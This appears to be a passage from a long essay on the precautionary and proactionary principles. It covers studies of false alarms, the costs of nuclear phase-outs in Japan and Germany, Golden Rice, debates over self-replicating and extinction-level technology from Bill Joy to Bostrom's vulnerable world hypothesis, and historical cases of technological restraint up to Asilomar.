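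Their treatment of nitrites is more persuasive. These preservatives prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, but can turn into chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials ordered producers to use less nitrite instead of banning it, and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the dangerous chemicals. The regulators seem to have done their job well, though critics had called the affair an unfounded scare.

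The share of false alarms depends mostly on the 32 undecided cases. Without them, the count is 28 real alarms and 4 false ones, or one false alarm in eight. If half of the undecided cases turned out to be false alarms and the other half real risks, the share would rise to nearly a third. At least one undecided case now looks more like a false alarm. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, though the case would still not meet the definition of a false alarm if few governments had imposed restrictions.

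Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They do establish that the critics they checked were careless, listing global warming, the hole in the ozone layer, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms. But a list of complaints is not a random sample of regulations, so 4 in 88 is weak evidence of how often regulators are wrong. It cannot support the conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, because nobody counted the two in the same way.

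### What caution cost

Hansen and Tickner refused to count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors mainly for financial reasons. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, however, governments closed reactors that were already running, and economists could try to measure the effect of the closures.

By May 2012, after the Fukushima accident, Japan had stopped all its reactors. Utilities imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi compared regions with large and small price rises. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths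 from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of the population. They also estimated that the evacuation around Fukushima had killed about 1,200 people, and that radiation had killed far fewer. They concluded that closing the reactors had done more harm than the accident.

The study should have weighed the harm from the closure against the chance of preventing another accident, since closing the reactors could not undo the one in 2011. If the next accident had also killed about 1,200 people, the closure would have had to prevent roughly one such accident in four years to be justified, which seems very unlikely. But the next one might have been worse. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a scenario in which people might have to leave an area extending 250 kilometres from the plant, which includes Tokyo. The earthquake also disrupted life more in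 some regions than in others, and the effects of that disruption are hard to separate from the effect of prices. The study makes a good case against keeping every reactor closed for years, but a weaker one against stopping them for a few months to inspect their defences.

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly records to train a statistical model of which power stations run under which conditions, then used it to estimate what would have happened from 2011 to 2017 if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total annual cost at about $12 billion in the first version of the paper and 3 to 8 billion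 euros in the published one.

The 1,100 deaths are a statistical estimate, not a count of identified people. The economists calculated them from the amount of pollution and from earlier studies of its effects, which is the usual method and a reasonable one. The main doubt is about the model's assumption that Germany would have built the same number of wind turbines and solar panels if it had kept its reactors. The phase-out was part of a political programme that also subsidised renewable energy. If closing the reactors helped to win support for that programme, the net number of deaths was lower. Even so, Germany could have closed its coal plants first, and it is hard to find a health argument for closing the reactors before them.

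The most disputed figure concerns Golden Rice, which scientists genetically modified to contain beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Wesseler and Zilberman used option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open, to calculate that a rational Indian government would have delayed the rice for a decade only if it perceived the cost of the rice to be at least $199 million a year. They estimated that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India.

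The estimate assumes that the rice was ready in about 2000. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that a child would have had to eat an impractical amount, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then struggled to make it yield as well as ordinary rice. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these problems, rather than the protesters, explained most of the delay. Supporters reply that strict rules on genetically modified plants slowed every step of the breeding. Both are probably right, in which case the 1.4 million years measure the harm from not having the rice, and caution caused only part of that harm.

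### Panics over new media

Some fears recur as new technologies appear. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a 1941 study that concluded that more than half of the children examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Adults had worried about novels before that, and have since worried about television, video games and smartphones.

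Orben divides the pattern into stages. A new technology spreads among young people, and parents and journalists become alarmed. Politicians call for evidence, and psychologists get funding to study it. They have no general theory of how media affect children, so they start again from nothing. By the time they have decent results, the technology is in wide use and people are worrying about a newer one.

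Orben thinks the cycle wastes research and leaves governments without useful advice while they could still influence how people use the technology. People who favour going ahead often cite such histories for a different purpose, to show that today's worries are as silly as the earlier ones. However, a panic that fades is weak evidence of safety, because people may have got used to the harm or looked for the wrong one. Radio did not ruin a generation of children, but economists who compared German districts with better and worse reception found that it helped the Nazis gain support once they controlled the broadcasts.

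### Cases chosen after the outcome

The people who debated whether to launch *Challenger* made a mistake that also affects most of these studies. To find out whether cold weather damaged the O-rings, they looked only at the seven earlier flights with damage. Those flights had taken place in both cool and warm weather, and no clear pattern appeared. The commission later added the flights without damage and found that three of the 20 launches at 19 degrees Celsius or above had damaged seals, compared with all four of the colder launches.

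*Late lessons from early warnings* has a similar gap, because it consists almost entirely of cases that ended badly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new technologies are harmful, and experts give early warnings for 45 of them and for 285 of the 950 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 45 | 285 | 330 |
| No warning | 5 | 665 | 670 |

A historian who studies the 50 harmful technologies finds that experts warned about 90 percent of them, and concludes that governments should listen to warnings. Another, who collects failed warnings, has 285 to choose from and concludes that experts raise false alarms. A regulator needs to know what percentage of all the warnings were right, which neither historian has found. In this example it is about 14 percent, so by the formula for permission, the regulator should restrict a technology after a warning if the possible loss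 is more than about six times the benefit. To find the real percentage, someone would have to collect warnings as experts make them and follow up on all of them.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people read the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those he had told that a particular outcome occurred thought it had been more likely, and they could not ignore what they knew when he asked them to. In 1898 asbestos was one of four dusty trades that the inspectors were watching. Deane's report on asbestos seems decisive to anyone who knows about the deaths that followed, but judging her warning fairly requires knowing what happened in the other three trades.

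Hindsight can mislead the other side too. If a company went ahead with a dangerous product and was lucky, the product appears in the record as a success, and people remember those who warned against it as cranks. Technologies that nobody built leave even less evidence. If a laboratory abandoned a promising drug in 1965 because of a doubtful result in rats, nobody knows whether it would have cured patients or been a disaster. Economists can estimate the cost of closing a reactor because it ran for years beforehand, but they have no such record for an invention that never left the laboratory.

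The historical record cannot show how likely a technology is to kill everybody. No list of past technologies could include one that did, because nobody would be left to write the list. The absence of such a case is therefore no reason for comfort. If half of all civilisations like ours destroyed themselves, historians in the other half would still find no example in their own past.

Even without this problem, a clean record would rule out less than people tend to think. If 100 major inventions had each carried a 3 percent chance of ending humanity, we would have had about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all, so surviving all 100 is only moderately good evidence that the average risk is below 3 percent. Most inventions, such as the zip fastener, could never have ended humanity, so surviving them is no evidence about the few that might. Near misses like the one at Duluth are better evidence,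 but Sagan could study that one only because the air force had kept records and later let him read them.

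## The argument over self-replicating and extinction-level technology, 2000 to 2019

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy proposed giving up some new technology. He warned that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could wipe out humanity, a claim that could not be settled from the historical record.

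An atomic bomb takes scarce uranium or plutonium and an enormous industrial project, so only governments have built one. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reports that Joy thought the new technologies more dangerous because nobody would need massive research facilities to use them. They might also copy themselves, so an engineered germ or a tiny machine could keep multiplying after its maker lost control of it, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, calculated in 1986 that if such a machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours.

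Joy proposed relinquishing the most dangerous technologies, including some of the research that leads to them, with inspections like those proposed for biological weapons. The Register doubted that this was practical. Joy's own reasons for worrying also give grounds for doubt, because inspectors can find a uranium plant much more easily than a small laboratory. Joy's proposal also needed agreement from almost everyone, and Szilard had failed in 1939 to get agreement from a handful of physics groups.

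The Register also asked whether the poor record of artificial intelligence might point to a law of nature that no machine can be more intelligent than its inventor. Forty years earlier, however, Samuel was already losing at draughts to a program he had written.

### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for his optimistic forecasts, had helped to alarm Joy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil agreed that self-replicating technologies were feasible and dangerous, but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that a government could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it comes out of a trend toward smaller parts in every industry. A broad ban, he said, would deprive cancer patients of treatments and push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. In *The Singularity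 Is Near* (2005), he added that only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce such a ban.

The argument that a ban would drive dangerous work underground is only partly convincing. A secret laboratory has trouble hiring people and buying equipment, so a ban might still slow the work considerably. But Kurzweil was right that a ban would also stop the people who could develop a defence. If honest biologists give up genetic engineering and a terrorist does not, there may be nobody left who can make a vaccine quickly.

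He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that engineers never build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another proposal was to keep the copying instructions on a secure central server instead of in the machines, so that an escaped machine could not reproduce. This would prevent many accidents, but a malicious designer could put the instructions back in.

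Kurzweil took some comfort from the record of computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He estimated that the harm they did was much less than 0.1 percent of the good done by computers and networks, because programmers had kept up with them. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought people would respond far more vigorously to something that did. They probably would, but programmers learned to stop viruses only after many computers had been infected. That delay was tolerable because owners could wipe their computers and start again.

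### Forecasts that leave out society

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, doubted Joy's forecast itself. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they complain that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial. A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), uses nuclear power as an example. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat every home and power every car. As late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. The forecasters had extrapolated from the technology and left out protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and the coal industry.

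Brown and Duguid make a similar argument about self-replication. By 2000 the population had grown about sixfold and food production had kept up, whereas Thomas Malthus's reasoning implied that the population would grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold. Anything that multiplies needs food or fuel and suitable surroundings, and people can often change those surroundings, as they did when they built sewers. Drexler's 68 billion machines would likewise need the right materials and enough energy. Brown and Duguid also point out that people who act on a warning can prevent the harm it describes.

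Brown and Duguid's best example of society's power was that consumers and farmers had just forced companies such as Monsanto to retreat over genetically modified crops. The example is less reassuring than they thought, because Monsanto needed customers and someone who wants to release a deadly germ doesn't. They reply that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. That is true of a virus that kills within hours, but HIV, which killed nearly everyone it infected before there were treatments, spread around the world because it took years to kill them.

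Their own forecasts were only partly right. They said nanotechnology was still on the drawing board, and nobody has yet built the self-copying machines that Joy feared. But they thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or learning abilities of a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five. The AI models of 2026 use language far better than a five-year-old, which shows that people who think hard about society can still be badly wrong about technology.

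### More's ten clauses

More meant his proactionary principle to replace the precautionary principle. He wrote a first draft, with seven clauses, after a 2004 conference at which Kurzweil was a keynote participant. The July 2005 version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), states that there are nine clauses but lists ten. The right-hand column below applies these ten to the hypothetical drug that cures a fatal disease but may poison the water.

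| Clause | What More wants | For the invented drug |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Those who want restrictions have the burden of proof | Objectors must show that the drug does damage |
| Objectivity | Explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate | Outside experts publish their method along with their estimate |
| Comprehensiveness | Consider every reasonable option and its indirect effects | Count the patients who die waiting, and the risks of other drugs |
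| Openness | Consider everyone affected and let them contribute | People downstream get a hearing |
| Simplicity | Use no more complex a method than necessary | Do not commission ten studies if one is enough |
| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | The disease comes before the suspected damage |
| Symmetrical treatment | Treat natural and technological risks alike | A death from the disease counts as much as a death from the drug |
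| Proportionality | Restrict only if harm is both significantly probable and severe, and allow for people's ability to adapt | Ask whether filters could clean the water before banning the drug |
| Priorities | Put people before other species, health before the environment, and immediate, likely or irreversible harm first | The disease is more immediate and certain, but the damage lasts longer |
| Renewal | Set a point at which to reconsider | Review the decision when the study ends |

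More (2005) revised the list that November. He merged triage into the clause on priorities and added a clause about letting people make their own trade-offs where feasible. The new clause would suit a patient deciding whether to take a risky drug better than someone who has no choice about the water they drink.

Much of the list is good administration, and the European Commission had already asked officials to weigh the costs of inaction and review their restrictions. The clauses on freedom, triage and proportionality most favour going ahead. More also objected that precaution works like an injunction that nobody has had to argue for in court. He preferred the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. This works if victims can prove what hurt them and the company can pay. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos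 producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims against it.

The clauses also give conflicting advice about a technology that might kill everyone. Triage would always put human extinction behind proven threats, because extinction is a hypothetical risk until it happens. A regulator might say that a 1 percent probability of extinction is too low to justify any restriction. But More also wants her to prefer the measure with the highest expected value and to give priority to irreversible harm. In 2005, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone meant about 65 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who died from all causes that year.

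### Kelly's technologies on permanent trial

Kevin Kelly, who had been the first executive editor of *Wired*, cut More's list to five rules in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, a post on his blog. He wanted people to:

1. anticipate both the horrors and the glories of a new technology;
2. keep testing it for as long as anyone uses it;
3. rank its risks alongside natural ones;
4. compensate people quickly for actual harm;
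5. find a better use for a harmful technology instead of banning it.

Kelly thought that no one could ever declare a technology "proven safe", because its most important effects appear only when many people use it. Early car makers worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but no test of a single car would have shown them what millions of cars would do to cities and the air. Users also keep changing a technology, so an old test may be a poor guide to how people use it now.

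This is a good argument for continuing to monitor products after they go on sale. It is a weaker argument for letting people use them straight away because, as Collingridge warned, a technology may be hard to change by the time its harm is clear. Compensating victims afterwards, as happens with car injuries, would be impossible if a machine consumed every living thing.

Kelly also thought that bans only move technologies elsewhere. Rather than ban the pesticide DDT, he would have moved it from spraying crops to protecting homes from malaria. The history of leaded petrol partly supports his view, since some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. But banning it in cars greatly reduced the lead people breathe.

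### How much the two principles differ

Holbrook and Briggle think More made the two principles look like opposites by describing precaution in its most extreme form. But More allows restrictions when harm is probable and severe, and many defenders of precaution want to count the risks of restriction. Two regulators could therefore start from different principles and write much the same rules for a new pesticide.

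They suggest that people stop arguing about the burden of proof and discuss the "burden of risk" in each case, which means deciding who must investigate a danger, who will be exposed to which harms, and who must reduce them. For fracking, a gas company might have to pay to test the groundwater and supply clean water if it polluted a well. This is more useful than asking whether fracking is safe or dangerous, and it makes it harder for a company to keep the profits and leave the neighbours with the risk.

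The two principles probably lead to similar policies when a regulator can stop an activity after the first signs of trouble. But for a technology that could end civilisation the first time it went wrong, there is no compromise between testing it before use and testing it in use.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Worry about extinction also divided people who wanted technological progress. Bostrom, who had co-founded an association in 1998 to promote using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, began with an extreme version of the case for speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that every year of delay in settling other stars is an enormous loss, because happy people could be living there.

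Bostrom assumes that our supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars and that an advanced civilisation could use each star to run 10⁴² computer operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the civilisation could simulate 10³⁸ people at once. If each lives for about a century, a century of delay would prevent 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. He also gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. With ten billion biological people around each star, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

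This seems to mean that people should develop technology as fast as possible. But a civilisation that goes extinct never settles the stars at all. Suppose that a surviving civilisation would last *T* years and that each year would be equally valuable. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total, and an additional extinction risk of *r* loses a fraction of about *r*. The losses are equal when

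*d* = *r* × *T*

If *T* is a billion years and *r* is 1 percent, *d* is ten million years. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. The number of stars and people doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both losses equally. The result depends only on the fact that the future could be very long compared with any delay. The EA Forum's *astronomical waste* notes that people who now write of "astronomical waste" usually mean the loss from extinction, not the loss from delay.

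A delay is worth this loss only if it makes people safer. If civilisation has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying itself each year while it waits, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point to the total risk. Someone who thinks a new technology would end that danger can therefore accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still want to hurry.

The result also depends on the moral premise that it is a great loss if happy people who could have existed never do. Many people reject this because they think morality is about how well things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway, and that nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom considers this "person-affecting" view and finds that it gives speed much more weight. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut short the lives of people already alive, by about 40 years on average. If advanced technology might also cure ageing,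 these people would have a strong reason to want it before they die.

The difference is enormous. In 2003 one percentage point of extinction risk meant about 63 million expected deaths among people then alive, while about 55 million people died each year from all causes. If the new technology would have saved all of those people, one percentage point was worth a delay of a little over a year, not ten million years. (Bostrom returned to this question in 2026, in work on when to develop superintelligence.)

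Discounting the future has a similar effect. If a happy life counts for 1 percent less with each year it lies in the future, a one-year delay also reduces the total by about 1 percent. But it is hard to see why a life should matter less because it comes later, so the premise about possible people is the more serious point of dispute. Most people would probably agree that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also ends everything humanity might have gone on to do. But the figure of ten million years follows only if the loss also grows in proportion to how long the future could have lasted.

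### Choosing the order of inventions

Joy and Kurzweil mostly argued about which technologies to allow, but Bostrom had suggested in 2002 that the order in which they arrive may matter as much. He proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. For example, a government could fund faster ways to make vaccines and delay research on making germs more contagious. Even if somebody eventually did that research, the vaccines would be ready. This requires much less than relinquishment, because a delay of ten years may be enough.

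It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen mentions Australian researchers who were trying to control mice by making them infertile and accidentally created a strain of mousepox that could kill even vaccinated mice. Joy had raised a related problem with Drexler's plan for a shield of tiny machines that would defend the planet like an immune system. He thought the shield might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect.

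A defence may also be impossible. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. A germ that would otherwise have been a recipe for ruin can be harmless if the population is immune, so inventing the vaccine first helps. But if some recipe worked despite any defence, the only protection would be never to discover it. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin one day. He admits this is partly an intuition, which he thinks physicists and chemists are more likely to share than economists.

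### The vulnerable world

Bostrom developed this possibility in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot deliberately forget an invention.

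Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by baking sand in a microwave oven. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the sand, and sooner or later people would have destroyed one city after another. Physics happens to make nuclear weapons depend on rare materials, so people avoided this outcome through luck rather than wisdom.

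Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. He thinks the world is vulnerable because police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, governments cannot reliably solve their worst shared problems, and among billions of people there will always be some who want to cause destruction. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had members who wanted to do so, as well as money and trained scientists. Its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 made no one ill, but its nerve gas attack on the subway two years later killed more than a dozen people. The attacks show that some people do want to kill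 on a large scale, and that it was still hard to do.

Ordinary policing would not be enough against a black ball. If one person in a million would use it, there were about 7,700 such people in 2019, and police who caught 99 percent of them would still miss 77. Bostrom therefore considers a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer if someone seemed to be building a weapon. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Some black balls, such as a weapon that rewarded whoever struck first, would tempt governments instead of individuals. He thinks protection against those would require a global authority strong enough to overrule any country.

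Kurzweil had objected to Joy that a ban would require totalitarian rule, and this system comes close to such rule. Even if the officers were kind and competent, they would dominate everyone they watched, in Maheshwari and Nyholm's sense. Nobody could escape by fleeing to another government, as people sometimes can now. More had warned in 2006 that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everybody. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might last much longer than earlier tyrannies, because it would have no foreign rivals and its subjects could not compare their lives with anyone else's.

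The objection fits Bostrom's own theory, because a permanent world tyranny would meet his definition of an existential risk even if everyone survived. On his terms, the system is worth building only if it lowers the risk of devastation by more than it raises the risk of permanent tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny, and he claims neither that the urn certainly contains a black ball nor that governments should build the system now. Nobody has reliable estimates of the risk of devastation or of tyranny, and governments that wanted more power over their citizens would have a motive to exaggerate the risk of devastation.

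Governments can also monitor materials and equipment instead of people. Many companies that make DNA to order already check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, which requires no surveillance in people's homes. This approach works as long as a weapon needs something that only a few suppliers can provide, as the atomic bomb did. It would not work for a weapon that could be made from a common material such as sand.

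## Cases in which a technology was held back

Nobody can return a ball to Bostrom's urn of possible inventions, but people might decline to draw one. Many writers doubt this because they think somebody will build any technology that is possible and useful, so refusing only affects who gets it first. Bostrom's careful version of this idea, the technological completion conjecture, holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology could give them.

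This conjecture is almost impossible to test, because "sooner or later" has no deadline. A technology that governments hold back for fifty years fits it as well as one that arrives in five. But governments usually want to know only whether people can delay a tempting technology for long enough to matter, and history does offer evidence about that.

### Collecting the cases

In 2022 two researchers published lists of such cases because they were worried about AI. One was Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who had earlier studied Szilard's attempt at secrecy. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared AI might kill everyone had spent years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious.

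She argued that people pursue very few of the technologies they could build. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans or edit babies' genes, for example, although no explicit international agreement prevents it. She also pointed out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould kills bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, so the economic pressure to develop even a very valuable technology can be weak.

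In one of her examples of excessive caution, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban shows that regulators can stop research for decades. It may have caused fewer deaths than that figure suggests, though, since nobody had licensed a strep A vaccine by 2025, long after the ban ended.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. This excludes inventions that people dropped because they expected them to be unprofitable. Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

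| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as cooling the planet with particles high in the atmosphere | $1 to 10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 to 10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
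| Challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers | $1 to 10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards rarely allowed them |

The last estimate is probably too high. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) suggests that challenge trials might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier. When vaccination began, COVID-19 was killing roughly 10,000 people a day by official counts, or about 300,000 a month. A vaccine that arrived a month earlier would have saved only some of them, because factories could not have made enough doses for everyone at once.

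Korzekwa himself mainly doubts whether anyone was strongly tempted to go ahead. If a country replaces coal with nuclear power, its people breathe cleaner air, but the power company cannot charge them for it. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months sooner. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of how a company would act if it expected to keep most of the profit.

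He finds that social norms can be very strong, particularly when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its existence as well as a fine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good.

But a norm may depend on a few people. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation*, scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering before 2006 because the subject was taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, published one, and the report says the number rose more than twentyfold in two years.

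The other researcher, Matthijs Maas, works on AI governance and uses a broader definition of a case. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes technologies that people delayed or abandoned for almost any reason. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas later listed about 160 candidates, but said many of them needed much more analysis. In April 2023 he applied this work to the AI debate in a Chalmers seminar, *Pausing AI?*

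Some of the proposed cases look doubtful. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine. But the batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range, which probably explains the loss better.

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the ones nobody built. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This is fair, but a search for abandoned projects will also turn up many that engineers dropped because they were bad ideas. Like the collections of past hazards, the lists of restrained technologies are also one-sided. They leave out failed attempts at restraint, so they show that people can hold a technology back but not how often an attempt succeeds.

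### China's fleet and Japan's guns

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors of China sent seven huge fleets under the admiral Zheng He across the Indian Ocean, and then stopped. This case comes up repeatedly in the debate over powerful technology. The website Human Progress uses it to argue against pausing AI. It blames the decision on the Ming rulers' fear of disorder, says they burned the fleet, and connects the end of the voyages to China's humiliation by Britain in the Opium Wars.

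Historians give more ordinary reasons for ending the voyages. The voyages were enormously expensive. Xia Yuanji, a senior minister, opposed both the voyages and the emperor's campaigns against the Mongols, and went to prison in 1421 for opposing a campaign. The voyages were also the project of one emperor, Yongle, and his eunuchs, whom many scholar-officials disliked. After Yongle died in 1424, his successor stopped the voyages, and the next emperor sent only one more fleet. Education About Asia likewise says the court ended the expeditions over domestic objections. The government was also increasingly concerned about the Mongols on the northern frontier, who defeated its army and captured the emperor in 1449.

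According to the Independent Chinese PEN Center's *China at sea*, Zheng He followed centuries-old trade routes to display Chinese power and make trade safer. His voyages were therefore not really exploration. The emperor gave visiting rulers goods worth more than the tribute they brought. The China Project's *The last voyage of famed Chinese admiral Zheng He* questions whether the voyages were peaceful. In Sri Lanka, Zheng He's troops captured a local king and took him to China.

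In 1436 the Chinese court banned the building of deep-sea ships, but there is little evidence that it burned the fleet, and many of the ships probably rotted. The ban on private sea trade, which Human Progress also blames, dates from 1371, so the great voyages took place while it was in force. The restrictions may well have done China great harm, but one decision about a fleet can explain only a little of its defeat in the first Opium War. That war began in 1839, four centuries after the last voyage, and Britain won it partly with steamships, which nobody had in 1433.

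People who favour restraint often cite Japan's supposed return from the gun to the sword. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, described how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns. He thought the samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. With nuclear weapons in mind, he wanted to show that a country can give up an advanced weapon and still prosper.

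Later work, notably by the historian David Howell, challenges much of this account. Farmers kept large numbers of guns, mainly to protect crops from wild boar and deer, and officials licensed them as something close to farm tools. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and both sides used them in a rebellion in 1637. The shoguns restricted guns but did not ban them. Perrin did not claim that guns disappeared altogether, but Maas's essay goes further and lists a 250-year firearms "ban".

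Japanese guns improved little during more than two centuries of peace because the country's rulers had little reason to buy better ones. They had already defeated their rivals at home, and no foreign power was threatening to invade. After American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese began to acquire modern weapons within a few years. The case is better evidence that a secure government can control a weapon than that rivals can agree to give one up.

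### Asilomar

In the 1970s biologists organised a pause in some genetic engineering experiments. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg doubted this but could not rule it out, so he put off the experiment.

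Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms and copy the product, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Many laboratories could now do what had worried Pollack, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would insert DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals. They also asked researchers to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA. They had no legal power to enforce this moratorium, but as far as anyone knows, scientists observed it.

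About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium. They argued for three days, some thinking that their colleagues were inventing dangers and others that nobody knew enough to say whether the dangers were real. On the third evening, lawyers told them that they could be liable if someone got hurt, and this seems to have focused their attention.

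The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. A laboratory could do the safest experiments on an open bench, but needed sealed cabinets and filtered air for riskier ones. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, also promoted using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do no harm. They decided that some experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous germs, should not go ahead with the precautions then available.

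In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the plan into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose their funding. The rules for some work were so strict that in 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team, which had no suitable laboratory at home, went to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to try to clone the human insulin gene.

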